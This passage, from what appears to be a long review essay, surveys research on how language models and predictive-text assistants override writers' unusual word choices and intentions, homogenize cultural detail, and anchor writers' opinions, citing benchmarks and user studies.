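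The researchers tested the method on models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five at once without probabilities. The table gives the average variety scores, on the same scale used for the Tülu poems.

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
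| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for five answers at once. But adding probabilities made more difference in human ratings of stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters scored pairs of stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, nearly all the improvement again came from the plain list.

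The larger models gained more variety than the smaller ones and lost less quality, as judged by another language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, users could also get more variety by asking only for answers below a stated probability, such as 0.01. Ordinary requests for a story about a bear repeatedly produced an old bear walking through a forest, while Verbalized Sampling produced a bear who worked as a tax accountant in Seattle.

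The variety score measures how much the model's answers differ from one another, not how faithful they are to what the writer meant. Suppose a writer asks for continuations of "the grief was punctual" and gets five, which compare grief to a storm, a lodger, a debt, a stain and a song. The set would score well even though none of the five develops the idea that grief is punctual. If she asks for a punctuation check instead, the best assistant would get a variety score of zero because it would return her sentence unchanged every time.

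Restoring a model's original variety wouldn't be enough either, because the model would still produce "punctual" after "the grief was" only once in 100,000 attempts. More options may help a writer who is still looking for her word, but once she has typed it, she needs the model to give her text more weight. The experiments on Verbalized Sampling didn't measure that.

### Reading implausible sentences

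The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, sought tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One task, Resisting Correction, came close to a copy editor's job. It asked models to repeat a passage exactly, including an unexpected word or error. Larger models were more likely to put back the expected wording. Farajidizaji and Raina link such results to memorized patterns that conflict with the task. A larger model has learned the usual wording better, so it has a stronger prior to overcome.

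Other researchers gave models the implausible sentences that psychologists use on people. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on 20 sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter", 1,000 times each. ChatGPT interpreted implausible sentences non-literally 74% of the time, and plausible ones only 3% of the time. Like Gibson's participants, it more often restored a missing "to" (92%) than ignored an extra one (56%).

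ChatGPT overrode the typed words more often than people had, although the two experiments didn't use identical materials. Gibson's readers restored a missing word about 54% of the time across several kinds of sentence. Vicuna, a smaller open model, gave non-literal readings of 50% of the implausible sentences and 37% of the plausible ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Its non-literal readings look more like poor comprehension than judgements about likely errors.

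The same researchers found that ChatGPT often overlooked a wrong word when the right one was easy to guess. They told the model to answer "wrong" if a question contained an error. One question asked in which Charles Schulz comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, though Snoopy is a dog. ChatGPT reported an error in only 13% of such questions. Ignoring "cat" does little harm in a quiz, but a writing assistant that did the same could miss a novelist's decision to turn the dog into a cat.

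Newer models handle simple versions of these sentences much better, but some still make mistakes when they have to do another task at the same time. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026), seven models answered questions about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". In one condition, the sentence appeared alone. In another, numbers and arithmetic signs appeared between the words, and the model had to ignore them. In the third, the model had to solve the arithmetic and answer the question.

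GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences fell further in the third condition than in the other two for four of the six constructions tested. o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern but stayed close to 100% correct. For the other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3), the numbers alone lowered accuracy, and solving the sums generally made little further difference. When models failed, they tended to rely on world knowledge and word order and make too little use of small words such as "by" and "to".

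The researchers also ran the experiment on people, but kept only 14 of 33 participants after checking their performance, a sample they considered too small for statistical tests. The gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points without arithmetic and 6.4 with it.

The study may understate the problem. Emura and Sugawara dropped any construction on which a model scored below 80% without the arithmetic. Every model scored below that on sentences built like "The mother gave the candle the daughter", so the results leave out the best-known example of an implausible sentence. On the other hand, people don't normally write sentences with sums between the words. A more realistic second task would be to shorten a paragraph, change its tone and fix its punctuation all at once. The experiment gives reason to suspect that an assistant would then lose more unusual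 meanings, but it didn't test this.

### Instructions that go against habit

A writer can try to prevent an override by saying explicitly what she wants. *Inverse IFEval*, which first appeared in September 2025, tests whether models follow instructions that go against their training. It contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, divided into eight types. The table describes each type, based partly on examples in the 2025 preprint, and gives the English scores of two versions of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025. The thinking version writes out intermediate reasoning before answering.

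| Type | What the model has to do | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that no option in a multiple-choice question is right | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write working code with no explanatory notes | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 57.9 | 21.7 |
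| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | Solve a changed version of a familiar problem | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow instructions that change partway through | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 68.5 | 51.9 |

OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, had the best overall English score, 75.66. Scores on intentional flaws ranged from about 14 for a smaller non-thinking Qwen3 model to 88 for o3. A model could score low on intentional flaws by tidying up its text or by making the wrong number of typos. Other language models did the grading, and in a check their grades matched human-verified ones 98% of the time.

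Thinking usually helped. The larger Qwen3 model scored 54.2 overall in English with thinking and 40.3 without it, and 70.6 and 43.3 in Chinese. The two versions may also differ in their later training, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues also found higher scores with thinking when they switched it on and off in a Doubao model from ByteDance. They suggest that reasoning lets a model interpret an unusual request, plan an answer and check a draft before answering. When the Doubao model chose whether to think, it did worse in Chinese than with thinking switched off. This could matter for writing assistants, because a model might treat a request to tidy a paragraph as too simple to need thinking.

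The exception that matters most for unusual intentions is question correction, where both sizes of Qwen3 did worse with thinking, in both languages. One question asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days at 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The model has to say that none is right, without being told to expect a trap. Reasoning helped these models carry out unusual requests that the user had spelled out, but it didn't help them notice on their own that the usual procedure no longer applied. Thinking models from other companies did much better, with o3 scoring 56.7 and GPT-5 60.0.

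On exam questions, Yang found that reasoning models had a lower branching factor than models that answered directly, even when the comparison cut both off at the same length. So reasoning can come with less variety but closer adherence to unusual instructions, although Yang and *Inverse IFEval* tested different models on different tasks.

Model size also matters. In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They told the models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment or double the answer to a sum. They counted how often each model still gave the normal answer, using only items it had answered correctly under the normal instruction.

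On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the smallest model ignored the instruction 96%, 80% and 71% of the time, and the largest did so 4%, 0.5% and 1.4% of the time. This reverses the trend in Resisting Correction, perhaps because later models had more training in following instructions. The improvement with size wasn't perfectly steady. The largest model solved 97% of the MultiArith arithmetic problems under the normal instruction, but when told to double the answer, it failed to do so more often than the model a third of its size. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, the researchers read the answer from the first word's probabilities, so the models couldn't reason before answering.

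Small models need little enough computation to run on a phone, and suggestions there have to appear before the writer types her next word. Both remedies, a bigger model and more time to reason, are therefore hardest for an assistant to use in a phone keyboard.

### Models released in 2026

The newest results come from *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which tested ten models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6. It first let each model answer a question in its own way and recorded features such as headings, lists or a closing offer of further help. It then repeated the question with three formatting instructions at a time, some that went against what the model had done by itself and others that matched it. This measures habit more directly than *Inverse IFEval* does, since a ban on bullet points only tests a model's habits if the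 model would have used them.

Qwen3.6-27B followed instructions that opposed its usual format almost as often as instructions that matched it. Given one instruction at a time, it followed 86.8% of the opposing instructions and 91.3% of the matching ones. Given three at a time, it followed 84.1% and 87.3%. The opposing and matching instructions asked for different things, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than habit.

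Consistency was a bigger weakness. The test was whether a model made a change every time an instruction called for it, across different combinations of instructions. The ten models scored from 34% to 65% on an average of their success rates for one, two and three changes at once. The best, Kimi K3, kept up a single change in 80% of cases and three changes in 50%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better when the prompt included a standard request to list the requirements, plan a minimal structure, leave out unrequested material and check the draft. The share of its answers that met all three instructions rose from 53% to 65%.

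The tests suggest that capable models have become much better at following a single explicit instruction that conflicts with habit. They now usually follow one, whereas in 2025 several well-known models failed most of the formatting questions in *Inverse IFEval*. *Inverse IFEval* and *ReFormBench* differ too much to put a number on the improvement. Even the best of the 2026 models in *ReFormBench* still find it hard to follow several unusual requests at once. *ReFormBench* also covers only format, so a model could follow every instruction in it and still replace "punctual" with "palpable".

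### The objection that the instructions are artificial

Few people ask for exactly six typos in three sentences. Zhang, Lei and colleagues accept that their instructions may have no practical use, but compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test, which can measure intelligence even though nobody meets them in daily life. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because psychologists have checked IQ scores against school results and other outcomes, whereas *Inverse IFEval* doesn't show that a high score predicts better treatment of real writers' unusual requests.

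The objection does show that the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed their questions by reversing the conventions of training data, and Gao and colleagues discarded the instructions that were easiest for models. A model that fails a third of such questions may fail a far smaller share of the requests people usually make.

Some strange requests are similar to ordinary ones. A novelist may want spelling mistakes in a child's letter, and a teacher may need a paragraph with errors for pupils to find. A model that can't make mistakes on request will serve both badly, even if they rarely ask.

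The benchmarks are also easier than real writing in one respect, because their instructions identify what is unusual. The writer of "the grief was punctual" doesn't add a note saying she means it, so an assistant could follow every explicit request to keep a strange word and still change hers. The experiments on implausible sentences are closer to her situation because the model is given only the sentence, but neither Cai and colleagues nor Emura and Sugawara tested a model released in 2026.

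## What suggestions do to the text people write

A finished text doesn't show whether a suggestion steered its writer, so researchers compare what people write with and without suggestions. This can reveal an average effect, but not which sentences a suggestion changed.

### Captions written on three keyboards

Kenneth Arnold, who complained that the usual evaluations treat people like transcribing machines, ran such a comparison with two colleagues in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020). They had 109 people each write captions for 12 photographs on their own touchscreens, and promised a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions.

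Each participant wrote four captions with each of three versions of a keyboard. One version always showed three suggested words, and another never showed any. The third showed suggestions only when the model assigned at least one of them a high enough probability, with the threshold set so that suggestions would appear about half the time.

The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have put it among its three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, even those written with suggestions turned off, so it measures the text and not how the person entered it. The measure is related to surprisal but coarser, because it only separates the three most probable words from all the others. In the caption "a train pulling into a quaint train station", five of the eight words were predictable. Another participant's caption for the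 same photograph mentioned an old brown train and a baby blue building, and seven of its 16 words were predictable.

The table gives the average number of words per caption.

| Suggestions | Predictable | Unpredictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shown | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |
| Shown only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |
| Never shown | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |

Captions written with constant suggestions had 1.14 fewer unpredictable words than captions written without them (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60), a drop of about one in six. With suggestions, captions had only 0.38 more predictable words, a difference that could be due to chance.

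### Skipping and substitution

Arnold and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the unpredictable words were missing. The first is that suggestions lead people to skip words. Suppose someone is writing that a player swings his racket on a green tennis court. As she is about to type "green", the keyboard suggests "tennis". She wants "tennis" one word later, but if she taps it now, she leaves out "green".

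The researchers checked how often this could happen in the 436 captions written without suggestions. In 299 of them, the model would at least once have suggested the word after the one the person was about to type. The unpredictable words most often at risk of being skipped included "red", "white" and "small". Captions written with constant suggestions also had about 0.3 fewer adjectives on average. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers thought of them after seeing their results.

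The second conjecture is substitution, in which the writer accepts a suggested word in place of her own. For example, she might have written "hitter" but takes "man" when it appears. Substitution replaces an unpredictable word with a predictable one, unlike skipping, which shortens the caption.

People wrote their longest captions on the keyboard without suggestions, where they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to tap less, they would have written their shortest captions there, so a desire to save effort doesn't fully explain the result.

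Suggestions also helped people avoid typos, which appeared in about 17% of captions written without suggestions and 6% of those written with constant suggestions. Autocorrection, which the keyboard lacked, would probably have narrowed the gap. Most people wrote faster with suggestions, though fast typists gained less, and participants reported less mental and physical effort.

Participants also liked the suggestions. Each of the 109 people chose the most helpful keyboard for accuracy, for specificity and for speed. Across the three questions, the keyboard with constant suggestions received 206 votes, the one with only high-confidence suggestions received 101, and the one without suggestions received 20. So at most 20 people chose the keyboard without suggestions as the most helpful for being specific, even though participants used the most unpredictable words on it.

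The size of the effect may not carry over to today's assistants. The model was a small neural network trained on captions of similar photographs, and it couldn't see the photograph the person was describing. A model that could see it might suggest "green" at the right moment, but might also make common descriptions more tempting because they would be right more often. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards had the same effect, but they expected the influence of suggestions to grow as predictions improved. The experiment may also have encouraged people to use suggestions, since 48 participants who ignored them in a practice round were told to try again.

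A text can lose an unpredictable word without losing meaning. Few readers would miss "green" before "tennis court", and the writer who skipped it may not have cared either. The result shows that suggestions remove the kind of word that carries an unusual intention, but not how many of the missing words mattered to the writers.

Longer suggestions appear to have a stronger effect. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable than single-word suggestions did.

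### Suggestions with a slant

The caption writers had no particular opinion about the photographs they described. An earlier experiment studied people who had formed an opinion before they started writing. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) asked 38 people to name four places they had eaten at and give each a star rating. Participants then reviewed all four on a keyboard that suggested phrases. The researchers skewed the suggestions towards praise for two of the reviews and towards criticism for the other two.

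Other people rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. This difference was about 77% of that associated with one extra star. The amount of criticism didn't reliably change, perhaps because even the negatively skewed phrases were slightly positive on average. Star ratings given after the writing also didn't reliably differ between the two keyboards.

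A keyboard's suggestions can lean positive without anyone intending it. Restaurant reviews on Yelp averaged 3.59 stars out of 5, so a model trained on them learns from more praise than complaint. The researchers tried to correct this by training on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. Even then, in 164 of 263 comparisons, people judged the model's phrase for the start of a sentence more positive than what the reviewer had written there.

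Participants made more favourable comments about the positive suggestions. One wrote that suggestions "definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that". Generic wording may bother a customer more if they want to describe a bad meal precisely.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, tested whether unlikely suggestions influence people as easily as likely ones. In the study, 414 people each wrote seven short stories on a phone, and the analysis covered 2,865 of the stories. Each story started from a given opening, such as "In the first 100 days, the new president was determined to focus". For 340 of the participants, the language model Llama 2 7B suggested up to three next words at a time. Hidden instructions, which varied at random from story to story, told the model which kind of character to suggest, such as a male or a female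 president. The other 74 participants wrote without suggestions.

The table shows how many characters fitted the gender stereotype for each one who didn't. For the spouses, fitting the stereotype means marrying someone of the other sex.

| Character | Suggestions that fit the stereotype | No suggestions | Suggestions against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 34.3 | 14.7 | 2.4 |
| Joe's spouse | 11.2 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
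| Detective's partner | 10.3 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Sherry's spouse | 8.3 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 7.6 | 6.3 | 1.2 |

Suggestions against the stereotype reliably changed the stories in every case except Joe's wedding. But even among writers who saw only those suggestions, stereotypical characters still outnumbered the others in every case. Writers more often rejected words that would make the president, the doctor or the detective's partner a woman than words that would make the character a man. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested female and male partners equally often, only 25.5% of the partners in the resulting stories would be women.

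Writers could also accept part of an unlikely suggestion and refuse the rest. When the model suggested a threatening woman as president, people wrote the president as a woman more often than they did without suggestions, but they made her benevolent.

Writers resist unlikely suggestions more than likely ones, but an unlikely suggestion can still change many stories because few people would have written that version on their own. A likely suggestion changes fewer stories, since most writers would have chosen that version without it.

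It is hard to tell from the totals how suggestions affected the few people who intended to write something unusual. For presidents, the reported ratios and group sizes imply that 3 of the 74 stories written without suggestions were about women (4%), compared with 3 of 176 when the model suggested men (under 2%). The drop could be chance, or the suggestions may have put off half of the people who would have written about a woman. The researchers found no reliable effect of stereotypical suggestions, but with so few unusual stories, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

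The participants were continuing a story that someone else had started, and may have had no plan for it. Baumler and Daumé point out that a keyboard's suggestions are unlikely to change the gender a writer gives a doctor when describing a real appointment. The results apply best when people are still deciding what they want to write.

### Cultural detail and help with English

People have their own intentions when they write about their favourite festival. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans inline suggestions of up to ten words.

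The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. When Indian participants wrote about a public figure, its first suggestion never matched the person they chose. The model adapted once a writer had supplied some Indian context, but writers had to supply it themselves while the model suggested other things.

Most people ignored these first suggestions. Of the Indians, 3 of the 24 who wrote without suggestions and 5 of the 36 who wrote with them chose Christmas, almost the same share. No one chose sushi without suggestions, and three people did with them. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about.

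The clearer change was in how they described it. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned earthen lamps, the worship of cows, and worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. An essay written with suggestions described family gatherings, gifts, and a time of happiness and warmth. One unaided writer described making biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted writer praised its "rich flavors and spices". The assisted essays were accurate and still about the writers' own festival and dish, but they lacked the details that only someone who knew the festival or the dish would have thought to include.

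These are selected examples from different people, so they can't show what either writer would have written under the other condition. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared all the essays by computer. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning. The statistical test overstates how certain this increase is, because it treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people. In a separate test, a program classified writers as Indian or American based on their leave requests. Its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60% with suggestions, which suggests that the changes went beyond dishes and festivals.

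The two groups also became more alike in vocabulary. Indian participants repeated words more than Americans did when writing without suggestions, but with suggestions their vocabulary became more varied and the difference almost disappeared.

Indian participants who had suggestions finished each task in about 35% less time than those who didn't, and Americans in about 30% less.

An older experiment found a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people, about 40% of them native English speakers, write four emails each. GPT-2, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, suggested zero, one, three or six phrases at a time. Non-native speakers accepted more suggestions than native speakers, and the increase when they had several to choose from was also larger. With one suggestion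 at a time, non-native speakers averaged 215 seconds per email, compared with 234 without suggestions, while native speakers averaged 148 seconds, compared with 140. These differences were too small to be reliable, but six suggestions at a time made both groups slower. About 22% of participants said the suggestions inspired them.

Suggestions changed which phrases people used. In birthday emails, phrases with "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without suggestions as with them. Phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common when people had suggestions. Non-native speakers were more likely than native speakers to report using words they wouldn't have used on their own. They also felt less like the author of the email, though most still felt they were.

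A stock phrase may be exactly what someone writing in a second language wants. If she wants to be polite and needs an English formula for it, she loses little of her meaning when "hope you are doing well" replaces another greeting. A suggestion does more damage when she wants to describe what happens in her house at Diwali and the model supplies what happens at festivals in general. In the experiment by Baumler and Daumé, participants with the most basic English overrode the model's suggestions least often, so those who gain most from help with wording may also be most likely to accept content they didn't intend.

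### What an accepted suggestion shows

Companies commonly judge suggestions by their acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that writers take. But a record of a writer's keystrokes looks the same whether she was about to type the suggested word, wanted another word and decided this one was close enough, or had no word in mind and liked how the suggestion read.

Writers sometimes edit suggestions after accepting them. Participants in the email experiment edited 21.3% of the suggestions they accepted. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian writers changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in about 63% of tasks, and Americans in about 59%. A writer might accept a ten-word phrase to save typing and then replace an adjective with her own.

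Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Of the suggestions that participants in that study didn't accept, 68.8% disappeared within half a second because the participants kept typing, so they may never have read them. A suggestion they read and declined could still have influenced their next sentence.

Acceptance also depends on what the person is doing at that moment. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code much as Smart Compose suggests prose. Using data from 21 programmers, a model given only the software's records predicted whether they would accept a suggestion with 61.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the data also included the programmers' later descriptions of what they had been doing, such as thinking or checking a suggestion.

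The acceptance rate depends on how researchers calculate it. Participants in the study of Indian and American writers accepted 1,476 of 12,015 suggestions, or 12.3%, but the average rate per task was 25% for Indians and 19% for Americans. The overall figure is lower, probably because people who reject suggestions type more words themselves and so see more suggestions. Buschek and colleagues counted only suggestions that stayed in the final email and divided them by the number of times a list of suggestions appeared. This gave 14.8% overall, 17% for non-native speakers and 12% for native speakers.

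Recent figures from widely used tools are mostly about code. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from 2025, reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new Copilot model but doesn't give the rate itself. Neither this figure nor the experimental rates show how often a suggestion matched what the writer meant.

### Why tuning for acceptance favours safe text

In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 100,000 people who type "the grief was" are about to type "palpable". If the assistant suggests it, those 2,000 accept. Suppose 5% of the other 98,000 also accept, because the word is close enough or reads well. That adds 4,900 people and brings the acceptance rate to 6.9%. About 71% of the people who accept were going to write something else, but the assistant counts every acceptance as a success.

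Now suppose the assistant suggests "real" instead. Only 1,500 people were about to type it, but it is vague enough that 8% of the rest will accept it. The acceptance rate rises to 9.4%, so an assistant tuned for acceptance would switch to "real" even though fewer people meant it. These numbers are invented, but they show how tuning for acceptance can favor a word that many people find tolerable over one that fewer people want exactly. "Punctual" would do badly under either approach, since only one person in the 100,000 was about to type it.

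GitHub says it originally tuned Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". Mozannar and colleagues likewise found that using acceptance as a reward when choosing what to display can lower the quality of suggestions.

GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters remain in the code, so suggestions that programmers accept and then delete score lower. A similar count for prose would detect when a writer accepts "palpable" and later deletes it, but not when she forgets that she meant to write "punctual" and keeps "palpable". Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, but writers have no comparable test for whether they have lost an idea.

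### Showing only confident suggestions

A simple remedy is to hide suggestions that the writer probably won't want. Using records from 535 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues estimated that Copilot could hide 25% of its suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected, and raise the acceptance rate by 7.2%. JetBrains' *AI code completion less is more* (2025) describes a similar filter for the company's code editor, intended to increase acceptance and reduce the share of suggestions that people cancel, edit or delete.

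Filtering suggestions can spare people interruptions. But it raises the acceptance rate without improving any of the suggestions, and those that remain are the ones people in general tend to accept.

In the caption experiment, which tested the effect on writing directly, people used 0.86 fewer unpredictable words per caption with the keyboard that showed only confident suggestions than with no suggestions. That was about three quarters of the reduction with constant suggestions, and the difference between the two keyboards could have been due to chance. Hiding the less confident suggestions reduced the number of predictable words, which may mean that people made fewer substitutions. But of the 488 places where a constant suggestion could have led someone to skip a word, 228 would have remained. Arnold and colleagues note that a suggestion that appears suddenly may attract more attention than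 one in a row that is always there.

A confidence threshold would protect some unusual choices. With a probability of only 0.02, "palpable" would probably stay hidden after "the grief was", and the writer could type "punctual" without seeing a suggestion. But she might begin a letter to a newly retired friend with "please accept my deepest", meaning to finish with "envy". The joke depends on the reader expecting "sympathy" or "condolences". The model would give those words a high probability, so the keyboard would show them just as she was about to type "envy".

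## How a suggestion anchors a writer's thinking

The writer who means "envy" already knows her joke, so she can ignore the suggestion "sympathy" and type her own word. But when a writer is still working out what to say, a suggestion may change what she thinks as well as how she words it. One possible explanation is anchoring, in which the first option people see pulls their later judgements or choices toward it.

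### Anchoring and its rivals

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10, and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

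In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Here the anchor was the result of the student's own first few multiplications.

A number from a wheel gives no information about Africa, so nobody had a good reason to move their estimate towards it. An assistant's suggestion is usually relevant and sometimes right, so a writer who moves towards it may be showing the same bias or may have learnt something.

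Effects other than anchoring could produce a similar result. In priming, seeing a concept makes related ideas come to mind more easily. In a default effect, people stay with the option already in front of them because that takes the least effort. In persuasion, a reason or a fact changes their minds.

Suppose a writer sees a suggested sentence about the benefits of social media. Anchoring should draw her opinion towards the view in the sentence. Priming should make her more likely to write about benefits, though she might deny them. A default effect should change her text only if she accepts the sentence. If the suggestion only persuades her, the same argument should persuade her equally well on a printed page.

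### From "what do I think?" to "do I agree?"

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. Each had used an inline assistant built on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to either praise or criticize social media. The participants watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared. From these accounts, the researchers derived a three-stage process.

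First, a suggestion takes the writer's attention. In one study, suggestions appeared when participants stopped typing for about two seconds, a pause writers often use to plan their next sentence. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Another, a trained writer, started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

Next, the writer decides whether she agrees with the suggestion. This is easier than coming up with an idea, and participants often had low standards for accepting one. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Others accepted sentences because they admired the prose. Two came to trust the assistant so much that they began pressing Tab without reading the whole suggestion.

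Finally, the writer edits the suggestion to make it her own. Participants shortened sentences, replaced words and added their experiences, but they usually kept the main idea. One accepted the claim that "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. This made the claim more cautious, but the participant was still arguing the assistant's point.

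This process is a particular problem for unusual intentions. The writer with only a vague idea about a clock had been asking herself what the grief was like. When the assistant suggests "palpable", she asks instead whether the grief was palpable. It was, so she accepts the word without comparing it with her own idea. Common descriptions pass this test easily because they are true of so many cases, which is partly why they are common.

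Suggestions sometimes influenced participants who rejected them. Two who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so its suggestions still affected what they wrote about. This fits priming better than anchoring, since their stated opinions moved away from the suggestions.

Most participants felt in control because they could delete or change anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered.

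The interviews are good evidence of how the writing felt but weaker evidence of what caused it. The interviewers asked questions such as "What did this suggestion make you think?", which assumes that the suggestion made the participant think something. People are also often poor judges of why they made a choice, even with a replay to remind them.

### Which ideas are at risk

Earlier interviews, also led by Advait Bhat, help to show when a writer is vulnerable to suggestions. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people in India to write two film reviews each while thinking aloud, the second with suggestions from GPT-2. They had trained one version of the model on favourable reviews and another on unfavourable ones.

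They separated having an idea from putting it into words. They never saw a writer drop her own idea for a suggested one, but they often saw writers drop their own wording. For example, one writer changed "warm and funny" to "funny and heartwarming" after noticing "heartwarming" on the screen.

Writers with only a rough plan were easier to redirect. One writer began a sentence with "The protagonists", intending to describe them in general terms. The assistant suggested the words "were different from each other", and the writer made that difference the point of the passage. The writer later confirmed that they would have written the general description next if the suggestion hadn't appeared.

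The finding that nobody abandoned an idea is only partly reassuring, because forgotten ideas are hard to observe and writers can't report a loss they didn't notice. One participant who did notice described reading an unrelated suggestion while forming a thought: "I lose that thought which I was going with."

The assistant's slant most influenced people who already partly agreed with it. One participant who found a film mediocre grew harsher as negative suggestions accumulated, partly because of a mistaken belief that the suggestions reflected opinion on the internet. People who strongly disagreed mostly became annoyed. The study had only 14 participants, all non-native English speakers, so these patterns are hypotheses for larger studies to test. The assistant also interrupted more than most commercial ones because it offered a suggestion after a pause of only 0.3 seconds.

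### Topics in 1,291 essays

*Reactive Writers* analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions to look for the same process on a larger scale. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had collected the records for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an experiment on the same question about social media. Some participants wrote unaided, and the others used an assistant that favoured one side.

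People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but spent only about 7.5% less time writing, averaging about 249 seconds per essay compared with 269 for unaided writers. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared for the unaided writers and got 72 seconds. They attribute the difference of roughly 40 seconds to reading and judging suggestions.

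The researchers then used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or keeping in touch with family. The table shows how suggestions about a topic related to writing about it.

| Measure | All text | Text the writer typed herself |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing about a topic if the assistant suggested it at least once, compared with never | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
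| Extra words about a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |

Odds differ from probabilities. If one in five writers would have mentioned loneliness without a suggestion, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 gives a probability of about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 gives about 29%.

The right-hand column is more relevant to writers' thinking, because pressing Tab can't directly explain it. But it doesn't show whether the writer or the assistant raised a topic first. If a writer types that social media makes teenagers lonely, a language model will probably continue with something about loneliness. The analysis adds up each person's whole session, so it counts loneliness as a topic that was both suggested and written about, even though the writer raised it. When building the assistant, Jakesch and colleagues had already found that their model followed the opinions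 of writers who argued strongly, so they added a second hidden instruction to pull it back to its assigned side.

People and models may also both mention a topic often because it is obvious, without either influencing the other. Addiction is one such topic in essays about social media.

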